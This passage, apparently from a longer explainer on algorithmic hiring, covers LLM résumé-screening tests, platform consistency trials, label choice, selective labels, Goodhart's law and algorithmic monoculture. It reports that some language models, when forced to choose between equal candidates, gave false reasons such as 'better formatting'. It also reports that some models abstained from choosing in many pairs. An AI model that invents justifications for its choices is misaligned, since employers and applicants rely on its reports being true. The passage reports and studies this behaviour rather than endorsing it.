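| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
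| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Nearly every model easily identified the better candidate when the pair differed by three qualifications, but had more trouble when they differed by only one. Castleman and colleagues suspect that close pairs are common among applicants for competitive jobs, so the first column of results may matter most in practice.

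For the median model, 93% of the errors on unequal pairs were abstentions, where the model refused to choose, and only 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.96 overall, so it preferred the weaker candidate in roughly 0.3% of pairs. The small Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 18%. If a recruiter reviews the undecided pairs, abstentions take up some of the employer's time. If the software has to rank everyone, it must break the tie somehow, and the better candidate may lose.

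The two measures also need to be read together. A model that always abstained would have perfect discriminant validity but zero criterion validity, and Llama 3.3 70B partly fit this pattern. Some models instead chose between equal candidates and gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the résumés were formatted much the same. When Castleman and colleagues forced a choice between equal candidates, several models picked white men least often, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Even apart from the law, an employer has reason to worry about a preference between groups, because the model is responding to something irrelevant to the job.

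When Castleman and colleagues adapted real résumés from a Reddit forum, criterion validity for software engineering jobs fell by 0.09 on average, and GPT-5 fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Rewording the instructions by hand lowered criterion validity by 0.06 on average, but Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.96 to 0.69. An employer that tests a model with one set of instructions can't assume that the result will hold for another.

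The newest models in the study date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But employers do not always get the newest model, because the vendor decides which one its product uses.

Castleman and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for validity. A model that often prefers a candidate with strictly fewer relevant qualifications is clearly unfit for screening. But real applicants are rarely so easy to rank. One applicant to the support firm has four years of experience, and another has two years and speaks Spanish. The test leaves out such pairs because nobody could say which choice was right without knowing how the two would perform.

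The test also assumes that the job description is right about what is relevant. In *Decision Traces*, insurance agents who matched the experience keywords tended to do worse, so a model that rewarded those keywords would pass the test while favouring weaker candidates. Passing may not always be necessary, either. If better-qualified support workers leave sooner and the firm cares mainly about keeping staff, the candidate with the extra qualification may be the worse choice. A high score therefore shows that a model can compare a résumé with a posting, but not that it can predict who will do the job well.

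### Scoring the same CV again

Researchers can test reliability without knowing anything about job performance, or even which of two candidates is better. Privacy International, a London campaign group, did this in early 2026 using free trials of two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Its *Humanless Resources?* describes how the group created ten identical postings for a technologist and ten for a legal officer. For each role, it sent one copy of the same CV to each of the ten postings, under ten test identities.

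Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. At the pass mark of 6 that the group used in a later round, two of the ten identical legal officer CVs would have failed. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist CVs a match of 28%. The group also completed 16 of Talenteria's video interviews, reading from a script. The same answers for the legal officer scored between 4.9 and 6.0, though the automated interviewer sometimes malfunctioned and asked a question twice, which may have affected some scores.

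Ten copies are enough to show that the scores were not fixed, but too few to show how often a real applicant would be wrongly passed or failed. They also can't be used to calculate the platforms' reliability, which depends on how widely scores vary between applicants, because the group used only one human-written CV for each role. A range of 1.73 points would matter little if other legal officers' scores ran from 1 to 10, but a great deal if most of them scored between 5 and 7.

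Privacy International then had ChatGPT write a CV for each role from the wording of the job description, and submitted it unedited. The technologist's CV had a placeholder where the degree, subject and institution should have been. On Talenteria it scored at least 4.4 every time, while the human-written CV never scored above 3.3. On Manatal, identical copies of it received both 55% and 78%, while most copies of the human-written CV received 28%. The legal officer's CV, which also had gaps, beat the human-written version on both platforms.

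This result bears more directly on job fit, since an employer would presumably prefer an applicant who names a degree to one who leaves the field blank. The most likely explanation is that the generated CVs repeated the posting's language, which raises similarity scores, though some models may also give higher scores to AI-written text. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, nor can it show that the platforms preferred a worse worker, because the generated CV didn't belong to a real person.

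Talenteria replied that it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and changed its scoring logic, so some of the results might not apply to the current product. It added that recruiters could now override a match score, and that employers should not rely on the software alone to hire or reject anyone. Manatal did not respond. Talenteria's answer is reasonable, but the company releases a new version about once a month, so an employer's own checks could go out of date just as quickly.

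A consistent score can have little to do with what it is supposed to measure. In 2021, a journalist took automated interviews for an invented office job, as reported in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*. Software from a company called Curious Thing gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English competency when she answered in English. She then answered every question by reading aloud in German from the Wikipedia article on psychometrics and got 6 out of 9, and she got 6 again when she repeated the German interview.

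Another vendor's software, MyInterview, transcribed the same German text as nonsensical English and rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the applicants the journalists had recruited. A psychologist working with MyInterview said that the software had inferred her personality from her voice, not the content of her answers. Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology at Rice University, told the magazine that intonation is not a reliable guide to personality. Curious Thing's co-founder said that nobody had tested its system in German before. Few applicants for an English-speaking job would answer in German, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well either product ranked the applicants it was built for.

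## Choosing what the score predicts

Before anyone can train a model to recognise good hires, someone has to decide which entry in the records will define one. Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained this step to the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. An employer wants software that finds "good" candidates, and the developer has to turn that into a question about one measurable property. Reasonable people will disagree about which property to pick, and more data won't settle the disagreement, because the software only estimates which applicants have the chosen property. Barocas and Selbst were mainly concerned with discrimination, but the same choice can make a score diverge from the employer's goals even before any applicant reacts to the score.

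The choice of what to predict often depends on which records exist. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of automated assessments in April 2019. Eight of the vendors built assessments from data about the employer's own past and current staff, and vendors generally let the employer choose the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. But many companies keep poor records of performance, so the developer may have to use whatever data is available. Other vendors scored applicants on traits such as "grit" and combined the results into a "fit" score with a custom formula, which needs no recorded outcome. Thirteen of the 18 websites had no information about whether the vendor had validated its scores. The vendors may have told their clients more, and their practices may have changed since, but Raghavan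 pointed out in *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* (Communications of the ACM) that vendors have no obligation to release validity studies.

### What common labels leave out

The easiest label to obtain is the recruiter's past decision, because tracking software stores it for every applicant, including the rejected ones. A model trained on this label predicts whom the recruiters would have picked, but not whether they were right. *Hiring as Exploration*, by the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, shows that such a model may be of little use. They built one from a large company's interview decisions. Given one applicant who got an interview and one who didn't, it scored the interviewed applicant higher 77% of the time, so it imitated the recruiters fairly well. But among the applicants who were interviewed, its scores were almost unrelated to who got the job, and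 those with higher scores were slightly less likely to get it.

A model trained on past decisions can also inherit the prejudices of the people who made them, as Barocas and Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014). Amazon's résumé model became the standard example. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a sports team. The engineers removed that penalty but couldn't be sure that the model had no others like it, and Amazon abandoned the project. Reuters also reported that the model often recommended unqualified people, so it served Amazon badly too. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

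A job offer is a better label than an invitation to interview, since the people who make the offer have met the candidate. But it still records the firm's opinion of the candidate, not their performance on the job. *Hiring as Exploration* suggests that a model might favour lacrosse players because social status or "cultural fit" has helped candidates through the hiring process. A model trained to predict offers would favour them for that reason even if playing lacrosse made no difference to their work.

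"Was hired" is a different label again, because the candidate also has to accept the offer. Suppose Maya, if interviewed for a support job, has a 40% chance of an offer and would accept it half the time, while Tom has a 30% chance and would accept 90% of the time. A model that predicts offers ranks Maya first, at 0.40 to Tom's 0.30, but one that predicts hires ranks Tom first, at 0.27 to Maya's 0.20. Maya is probably less likely to accept because other employers want her too. A firm that finds interviews expensive may have good reason to prefer Tom, but it should know that his higher score comes from his willingness to take the job.

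As described above, scoring applicants on predicted length of stay can penalise strong problem-solvers who get better offers. It can also reward factors unrelated to ability. Barocas and Selbst describe a tool from the company Evolv that estimated how soon employees would leave. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Evolv ignored it because distance can correlate with race, though other companies went on using it. Living nearby may well help people stay without making them better at resolving customers' problems. A support firm that selected on predicted length of stay alone would therefore advance some mediocre applicants who live nearby and reject some excellent ones who live farther away.

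Supervisor ratings measure the work more directly, but supervisors see only part of it. A manager may notice who speaks up in meetings but not whose customers never need to call back. Barocas and Selbst give the example of managers who rate disabled workers lower for equally good work. A model that uses those ratings is trained as if they were accurate, so the employer turns away people who would have done as well as those it hires.

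Sales figures can mislead a model even though they look more objective. Suppose the support firm starts selling upgrades by phone, and managers route the most likely buyers to staff with sales experience. Experience will then predict sales even if it doesn't make anyone better at selling, and the model will wrongly favour experienced applicants. Sales figures also leave out the customers who felt pressured and cancelled a month later, so pushy sellers look better than they are.

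Similarity scoring uses the job description in place of a label and doesn't account for whether its requirements matter for the job. Joseph Fuller, who led the *Hidden Workers* research, told Communications of the ACM that screening had excluded nurses and graphic designers for lacking experience or degrees in programming when they only needed to use a computer. He said some advertisements for shop assistants now list an average of 30 skills, although employers know of four or five attributes that go with success. Similarity scoring favours résumés that closely match the posting and people who have held an identical job before.

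### Filters on degrees and employment gaps

An employer that uses a filter decides for itself what predicts success, without consulting data. Fuller's "classic proxy" is a degree requirement for a job that doesn't need a degree. Employers who filter out applicants with long gaps in employment told Fuller and colleagues that recent experience tends to mean better professional skills. That may be true on average, but a filter outweighs everything else in the application.

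Suppose 200 of the support firm's 1,000 applicants have an employment gap of more than six months, and half of them would do well in the job, compared with 60% of the rest. A gap filter would reject 100 people who would have done well. The firm might hardly notice, since 480 good candidates would remain for 100 jobs. It would notice if it were short of applicants, and in Fuller and colleagues' survey, 69% of business leaders said they had fewer candidates than their organisation needed.

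The survey's best-known result is the 88% figure mentioned earlier, the share of employers who believed they were screening out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs. For jobs below degree level, the share was 94%. Fuller and colleagues asked only employers with a recruitment management system whether their hiring system filtered out people who could do the job but didn't fit the exact criteria in the job description. The 88% combines the answers "always", "often" and "sometimes". Just over a quarter of employers chose "sometimes", which an employer could honestly answer if it had wrongly rejected one applicant in a thousand.

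The executives could not have known either, since they had never seen the rejected applicants work. Another set of answers shows how far opinion may have shaped the results. Fuller and colleagues asked how workers from overlooked groups, such as carers and the long-term unemployed, compared with other staff. At companies that had hired more than 40 of these workers in the past year, 60% of respondents rated them as more productive. At companies that had hired none, 30% still did.

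The survey is good evidence that executives distrust their own filters, but it doesn't reliably show how many good applicants those filters remove. Its less well-known results about recent hires may be more informative. Nearly half of the business leaders (47%) said that at most half of their recent hires below degree level met every requirement in the posting. Employers were evidently willing to waive many of their "requirements" once they were considering a particular applicant, though the survey doesn't show how those hires performed.

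### Outcomes that nobody records

Even a perfect label would leave a gap in the data, because only people who were hired have one. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It can cause lasting errors in the score itself, whereas range restriction, described earlier, makes it hard to measure how good a score is.

Suppose that 800 of the support firm's 1,000 applicants have worked in support before and the other 200 come from restaurants. If the firm hired them all, 60% of the support workers and 70% of the restaurant workers would do well. Suppose the firm also has a label that records without error whether each hire does well. Last year its recruiters hired 98 support workers, of whom 59 did well, and two restaurant workers, of whom one did well. A model trained on these records estimates a 60% chance of success for support workers and 50% for restaurant workers. The firm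 needn't have been especially unlucky to get this result, because the chance that at least one of two restaurant workers fails is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

This year the firm hires the 100 applicants with the highest scores, all from support. About 60 do well, as the model predicted. The firm learns nothing new about restaurant workers, so their estimate stays at 50%, and next year it will do the same again. Each year it ends up with about 60 good workers when it could have had 70, yet the model looks accurate whenever the firm checks it against its records. If the model had overrated restaurant workers instead, the firm would have hired some and discovered the error, but employers almost never find out which applicants they wrongly rejected.

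Some developers count everyone the firm turned down as a failure. *Hiring as Exploration* describes this approach as common but rejects it because it confuses the recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. In the example, the success rate would become 59 out of 800 (7.4%) for support workers and 1 out of 200 (0.5%) for restaurant workers. The model would then rate a support background about 15 times as promising as a restaurant background, although nearly all of that difference comes from whom the recruiters chose to hire.

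Another remedy is to use records from other employers, some of which may have hired many restaurant workers. Raghavan and colleagues explain that pooled data make the estimates less erratic but pull the model towards predicting success at other employers, where the jobs may differ. A small firm may have to pool data because it has too few records of its own to train a model. A large firm could collect the missing records itself, if it were willing to hire some people its model doesn't recommend.

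### A bonus for uncertainty

*Hiring as Exploration* tested a systematic way of doing this, though at the interview stage. The data cover 88,666 applications to one Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and about 90% of first interviews did not lead to a hire. The economists trained an ordinary supervised model on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, each labelled by whether they were hired. A model of this kind learns from the labelled examples, then picks whoever has the highest predicted chance of being hired. Given one interviewee who was hired and one who wasn't, it ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

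The alternative model started from the same predictions but added a bonus:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty term grows as an applicant's combination of characteristics becomes rarer in the training data. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, the model gives the higher rank to the one it has less information about. If that applicant turns out badly, the model lowers its prediction for similar people. The uncertainty term shrinks as results accumulate.

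In the support firm, the standard error of each group's success rate could serve as the uncertainty term. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of people hired. Restaurant workers would then score 0.50 + 1.96 × 0.35, or 1.19, and support workers 0.60 + 1.96 × 0.05, or 0.70. (A score above 1 can't be a probability, but only the order matters.) With a bonus this large, restaurant workers would get every job, so a cautious firm might hire at most 20 of them. If 14 of the 20 did well, the firm would have 15 successes out of 22, or 68%, and the model would rank restaurant workers higher even without a bonus. If they were in fact worse and only ten did well, the firm would have a one-time loss of about two good workers compared with hiring 20 support workers.

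The economists ran both models on the 39,947 people who applied from January 2018 onwards. They set each model to select as many people for interview as the recruiters had.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Model with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Share who are Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share who are women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

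Both models were far better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, but the two models picked rather different people. Among applicants who were interviewed, the models' top quarters overlapped by only 42%. When two scores predict the label about equally well but pick such different people, the employer can't use the label alone to decide which group it prefers.

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because many of the people they selected were never interviewed. The economists inferred those outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar records. If recruiters had interviewed one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each of those interviews counted ten times. This method works only if recruiters weren't picking better applicants using information missing from the data. The economists could test this because the company assigned résumés to recruiters at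 random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters were using such information, the applicants approved by strict recruiters should have done better at interview than those approved by lenient ones, but they did not.

A more cautious comparison gave smaller gains. The economists looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their résumé had gone to a lenient recruiter. Of those in the upper half of the supervised model's scores, 8.5% were later hired, compared with 5.6% in the lower half. An employer that used the model only to decide borderline cases should expect a gain closer to this than to the tripling in the table.

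The evidence for exploration also comes partly from simulation. In the real data, neither model visibly learned anything over the 16 months, perhaps because each could update only on people the recruiters had also interviewed. The economists then simulated a steady rise in one group's chances of being hired. The model with the bonus detected the change sooner because it was already selecting some people from that group.

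The main limit is the label "was hired", which means that an applicant met the firm's own criteria and took the job. If the interviewers favored smooth talkers, a model that selected more of them would score well in the table. The ratings and promotions discussed earlier are little help, because only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had ratings. Among 180 hires with usable ratings, people who scored highly on a model that predicted offers were more likely to get the top rating, while scores from a model that predicted hires showed no clear relationship with ratings. The offer models' scores showed no relationship with promotions. These samples are too small to establish which label is better, but they show that the choice might matter.

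Exploration also takes less time and money at the interview stage than later in the process. A wasted interview takes a few hours and gives a result within weeks. If the label is a year's performance, each experiment costs a salary and takes a year.

### What vendors and platforms optimise

A vendor has to please whoever buys the software, usually a department that has to fill vacancies quickly and cheaply. Fuller and colleagues argue that recruitment systems work exactly as designed, minimising the time and money that recruiters spend on finding candidates. Software that cuts 1,000 applications to 50 overnight meets that aim, and no report records the good applicants among the 950 it rejected. Fuller mostly blames the employers who ordered such software, but he also thinks that vendors should warn them how many strong candidates it will exclude. *Hidden Workers* recommends judging recruiters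 by how soon new staff become productive, how many leave and how many advance. If employers did so, vendors would have a reason to predict those things.

Job platforms have less information than employers about what happens after a hire, and they serve both employers and job seekers. LinkedIn's engineers report in published papers that they train its search tool for recruiters largely on accepted messages, meaning messages from recruiters to which the candidate replied with interest. This label is useful because it reflects both people's interest, arrives within days, and requires no data from the employer. But it doesn't cover the interview, the offer, or the candidate's work after being hired.

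Suppose a recruiter searching for support staff would write to either of two people if they appeared at the top of the list. One is outstanding but content in her job, and answers one message in ten. The other is adequate and looking for work, and answers six in ten. A ranking by expected replies puts the adequate candidate first. That order may be right for a recruiter with an afternoon to fill a vacancy, but it's wrong for a firm that would gladly send ten messages to get the outstanding candidate. Clicks are an even weaker label, since a recruiter can click on a profile because of a famous employer's name and close it five seconds later.

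Charging employers for each application creates another conflict, because the job board earns more when more people apply, whether or not they suit the job. The board can't ignore quality, since disappointed employers may leave, but an employer who hires a poor worker will rarely trace the problem back to the order in which a website listed the candidates. Even a small firm that has never bought a scoring tool faces this problem if it advertises on LinkedIn or ZipRecruiter, because it relies on the site's choice of what to predict.

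### When a short-term label is good enough

Vendors can fairly reply that every label is imperfect and that employers can't wait five years for a better one. A short-term label may even give the better score, because more people have it. If the score carries no information about long-term value beyond what it reveals about the label, then

r(score, long-term value) = r(score, label) × r(label, long-term value)

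Suppose the support firm knows how many problems 2,000 past employees each resolved in their first three months, and that this number correlates at 0.8 with their value to the firm over three years. A score that correlates at 0.45 with the three-month figure will correlate at 0.36 with long-term value. The firm has three-year records for only 150 people, and a score trained on those might correlate at only 0.25 with long-term value, so the firm should use the three-month label.

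The formula can be badly wrong if the condition stated before it fails, and the condition can fail even when the label and the goal are closely linked. In the earlier example, 50% of strong problem-solvers last the year and resolve 20 problems a day, while 70% of weak ones last the year and resolve ten. If the two groups are equal in size and leavers count as resolving none, staying the year has a correlation of 0.88 with the number of problems a person resolves per day at the end of it, so staying looks like an excellent label. A score that favours weak solvers has a correlation of 0.20 with staying, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.18 with problems resolved, but the actual correlation is −0.19. The formula fails because strong solvers are less likely to stay but resolve more problems if they do.

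An employer should check the score against the later outcome, even if it has only a few hundred older records, too few to train a model on. If applicants with high scores three years ago are now among the better workers, the short-term label is probably a useful proxy, at least for the kinds of people the firm hires. The check is worth repeating within groups for whom the label might be misleading, such as people with long commutes or attractive alternatives.

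A short-term label can also be good enough when the employer wants only a short-term result. The company in *Hiring as Exploration* needed about ten interviews for each hire. At the rates estimated for the two models, it would need three or four, which would save its senior staff time even if the new hires were no better than before. That is useful to a firm that trusts its interviewers. A firm that relies on unstructured interviews would save the same hours, but its model would learn to find people who do well in those interviews, which predict job performance poorly.

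## What happens when hiring relies heavily on one score

The more an employer hires whoever scores highest, rather than treating the screening score as one fact among several, the more the gap between score and job fit matters. The usual warning about this is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom, he wrote that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later, better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

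Applied to hiring, the law suggests that a score becomes a worse measure of job fit the more heavily an employer relies on it. Whether the employer should then rely on it less depends on why the score and job fit diverge.

### Four kinds of failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to lump together. They model someone who cannot observe the goal and so accepts everything that scores above a cutoff. An employer does the same when it hires everyone above a certain score.

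The regressional variant arises whenever a measure is imperfect. Some of the support firm's top scorers would be excellent at the job, and others only look good on their résumés. The firm hires both kinds when it selects for high scores, so on average its hires will do worse than their scores suggest.

In the extremal variant, very high scores fall in a range where the usual relationship between score and performance no longer holds. The logistic model described earlier started from −1 and added 0.5 for each year of support work. If nearly all the firm's past staff had under six years of experience, their records provide little or no evidence about someone with 20. The model still gives that person a score of −1 + 10 = 9, which means a 0.9999 chance of staying a year. But they may be hoping for a manager's job and leave within months.

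The causal variant comes from the employer's own actions. Suppose staff who took an evening course in customer service do better, mostly because keen people sign up for such courses. The employer notices the pattern, adds the course to its score and pays for every applicant to take it. All scores go up, but the course no longer identifies keen applicants. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to building so many windmills in one area that they change the wind the planners had measured.

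In the adversarial variant, other people pursue their own aims, as when applicants copy the wording of the job posting into their résumés. The first two variants can occur without anyone changing their behaviour, so simple arithmetic can show when relying more heavily on a score does harm.

### Why stricter selection usually helps

Suppose again that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The mean performance of the people hired is then r times their mean score, where r is the correlation between scores and performance.

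To find the mean score when the firm hires everyone above a cutoff c, let φ(x) be the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(c) the share of applicants below c. The mean score above c is the integral of xφ(x) from c upwards, divided by the share of applicants above c. Because the slope of φ at x is −xφ(x), the integral comes to φ(c). So

mean performance of those hired = r φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

When r is 0.5, an employer that hires the top 10% of applicants has a cutoff of 1.28, and its hires have a mean score of 1.75 and a mean performance of 0.88. If it hires only the top 1%, the cutoff is 2.33, the mean score is 2.67 and the mean performance is 1.33. At the support firm, the average applicant would resolve 15 problems a day, with a standard deviation of 5. The top 100 of the 1,000 applicants by score would average 19.4 problems a day, and the top ten would average 21.7. A manager who took the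 scores at face value would expect 23.8 and 28.3.

The shortfall grows from 4.4 problems a day to 6.6 as the firm becomes stricter. But the hires also get better, so the firm has no reason to be less selective. It only needs to lower its expectations by multiplying each score by r. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule gives this correction.

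If r is the same for everyone, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking if the firm knows more about some applicants than about others. Suppose one applicant scores 2.0 on a thin résumé and another scores 1.5 on a detailed work history. If scores correlate with performance at 0.4 for thin résumés and 0.6 for detailed work histories, the applicants' expected performance is 0.8 and 0.9, so the firm should prefer the second applicant.

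### When the highest scores mislead

Now suppose the software misreads one popular résumé template. The 5% of applicants who use it get scores that average 2 instead of 0, with the usual spread, and these scores are unrelated to how well they would do the job. Their performance averages 0, like everyone else's. For the other 95%, the score still correlates at 0.5 with performance.

The cutoff for the top 10% is now 1.49. About 70% of template users score above it, compared with 7% of other applicants, so template users take 35% of the jobs. The other hires are good, with a mean performance of 0.96, but the mean for all hires is only 0.63. When the employer hires only the top 1%, the cutoff rises to 2.95 and template users take 85% of the jobs. Mean performance then falls to 0.24, so stricter selection makes the hires worse in this case.

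The table compares this with two other cases. The second column assumes that the software misreads nobody. The last column assumes that the software adds 2 to the template users' scores, which are otherwise as informative as anyone else's.

| Share of applicants hired | Mean performance, no misreading | Template users among the hires | Mean performance, misread scores uninformative | Mean performance, misread scores valid but 2 too high |
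|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 35% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 1.03 | 52% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 85% | 0.24 | 0.87 |

The harm therefore depends not only on the size of the error but also on whether the misread scores still rank template users correctly among themselves. If they do, the firm loses a good deal of performance but still gains from being stricter. If those scores are uninformative, performance peaks when the firm hires about 11% of applicants and declines as it hires a smaller share. Even then, the top 1% are better than the average applicant. They would be worse than a random draw only if template users were also weaker workers. For example, if template users had a mean performance of −0.5, the top 1% would average −0.18.

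A firm with enough records of hires across the whole range of scores could notice the problem, because it would see performance rise with the score and then fall. Under the assumptions in the fourth column, expected performance is 0.72 for an applicant who scores 2 but only 0.39 for one who scores 3. A firm that hires only the top 1% has no lower-scoring employees to compare them with. Selection this strict is common, since a single vacancy often draws 100 applications, although most employers interview a shortlist before they choose.

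*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains the difference between these cases more generally. It treats the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law holds. The law becomes strong if the errors have a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge differences in the goal. Among the highest values of the measure, higher values then go with lower values of the goal. Most screening scores have a maximum, such as 1 or 100, but this does not protect an employer if most applicants who reach it have large errors.

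Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional variant "cannot be avoided". This is true in that the people an employer picks on an imperfect score will, on average, fall short of it. But relying more heavily on a score does not always do harm. In the first case, hiring the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises staff performance from 0.88 to 1.33.

### One ranking for several employers

A whole labour market can also come to rely on one score. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used Hirevue's algorithms by May 2023. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if everyone plants the same crop. The obvious worry in hiring is that one unexpected fault could likewise affect every employer at once.

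*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can be worse off when they share a ranking, even if nothing unexpected happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use either its own recruiter, who ranks candidates independently of the other firm's recruiter, or a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms.

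A simpler invented case shows how this can go wrong. Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 3 and Cleo 0. Each recruiter ranks them correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order 30% of the time. The vendor ranks them correctly 76% of the time and in reverse order 24% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses the vendor | Other firm uses its recruiter |
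|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the vendor | 5.30 | 5.85 |
| Firm uses its recruiter | 5.25 | 5.42 |

Each firm gets a better hire on average by using the vendor, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, their hires average 5.30, compared with 5.42 if both rely on their own recruiters. The firm that hires second always gets Ben under the shared ranking, but with separate recruiters it has a 70% chance of picking Ana if the first firm mistakenly hires Cleo. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

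They proved that if two conditions hold, then for recruiters of any given accuracy, there is some more accurate shared ranking that both firms would choose and that would leave both worse off. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of a ranking is still better, on average, than the person in second place. In the example, when the recruiters disagree, one puts Ana first and the other Cleo. Their top choices are worth 5 on average, which is more than Ben's 3. If Ben were worth 6, the condition would fail, and two firms choosing between equally accurate rankings would do better to share one. The second condition is that whoever hires second benefits when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

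Both conditions hold for three applicants if errors follow a bell curve, regardless of the applicants' quality. But Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 applicants and a different distribution of errors in which the first condition fails. In one standard model of ranking, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking.

The theorem also applies only to some levels of accuracy. In the example, both firms adopt the vendor's ranking and end up worse off only if it is correct between about 75.3% and 78.4% of the time. A more accurate ranking would benefit both firms. If the ranking were less accurate, a firm whose rival used it would do better to keep its own recruiter.

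The losses in the published examples are small. With three applicants whose values are spread evenly around zero, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4%. In an example with three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire was 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it. They point out that such a small, steady loss would be hard to notice.

Later research has mostly made the problem look less serious. Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cites a bound for firms that choose freely among ranking methods, under which the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice what the firms actually get, and usually much less than twice. Raghavan also co-wrote the original theorem. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the hiring markets it models, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall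 welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms that share a ranking take account of the competition instead of simply following the ranking.

Separate rankings could have a bigger advantage when there are many employers. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model by Peng and Garg in which a candidate gets an offer if any one firm's score for them is high enough. If the firms' errors are independent and rarely very large, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100% as the number of firms grows. If the errors are thick-tailed, meaning very large ones are more common, then in the limit every candidate has the same chance of a job, however good they are, because the highest of many scores mostly reflects the largest error, as the template users' scores did.

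The independence assumption also makes separate rankings look better than they are. Recruiters at different firms share prejudices, for instance in favour of attractive candidates and against foreign accents, and different vendors may train their models on overlapping data. An employer that switches vendors for a second opinion may therefore get a similar ranking.

### Rejection from every position

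*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* provides the best evidence so far of what happens to real applicants when many employers use one vendor. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor that scored people on how they played online games. The dataset covers 3.4 million applicants and their 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications did not get one, and the researchers treat this as rejection because each position drew about 2,400 applications, more than recruiters could read. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for any other position the person applied for.

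Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected everywhere they applied, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The researchers also calculated how often the same positions would all have made a rejection if each had assessed a different, randomly chosen person. The real rate was higher for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, four positions would all reject the same person about 3% of the time. The 4% figure is based on very few people, about 21 of the 522 who applied to exactly ten positions.

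The pattern could arise even if the scores were right. Suppose that half of all applicants are strong and face a 20% chance of rejection at each position, while the other half are weak and face a 60% chance. The average rejection rate is 40%, so if every applicant faced that rate, 2.6% would be rejected from all four positions they applied for. With this mix of applicants, 6.6% would be, even if every employer decided separately and the scores worked as employers wanted. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the applicants' quality or of the models' validity.

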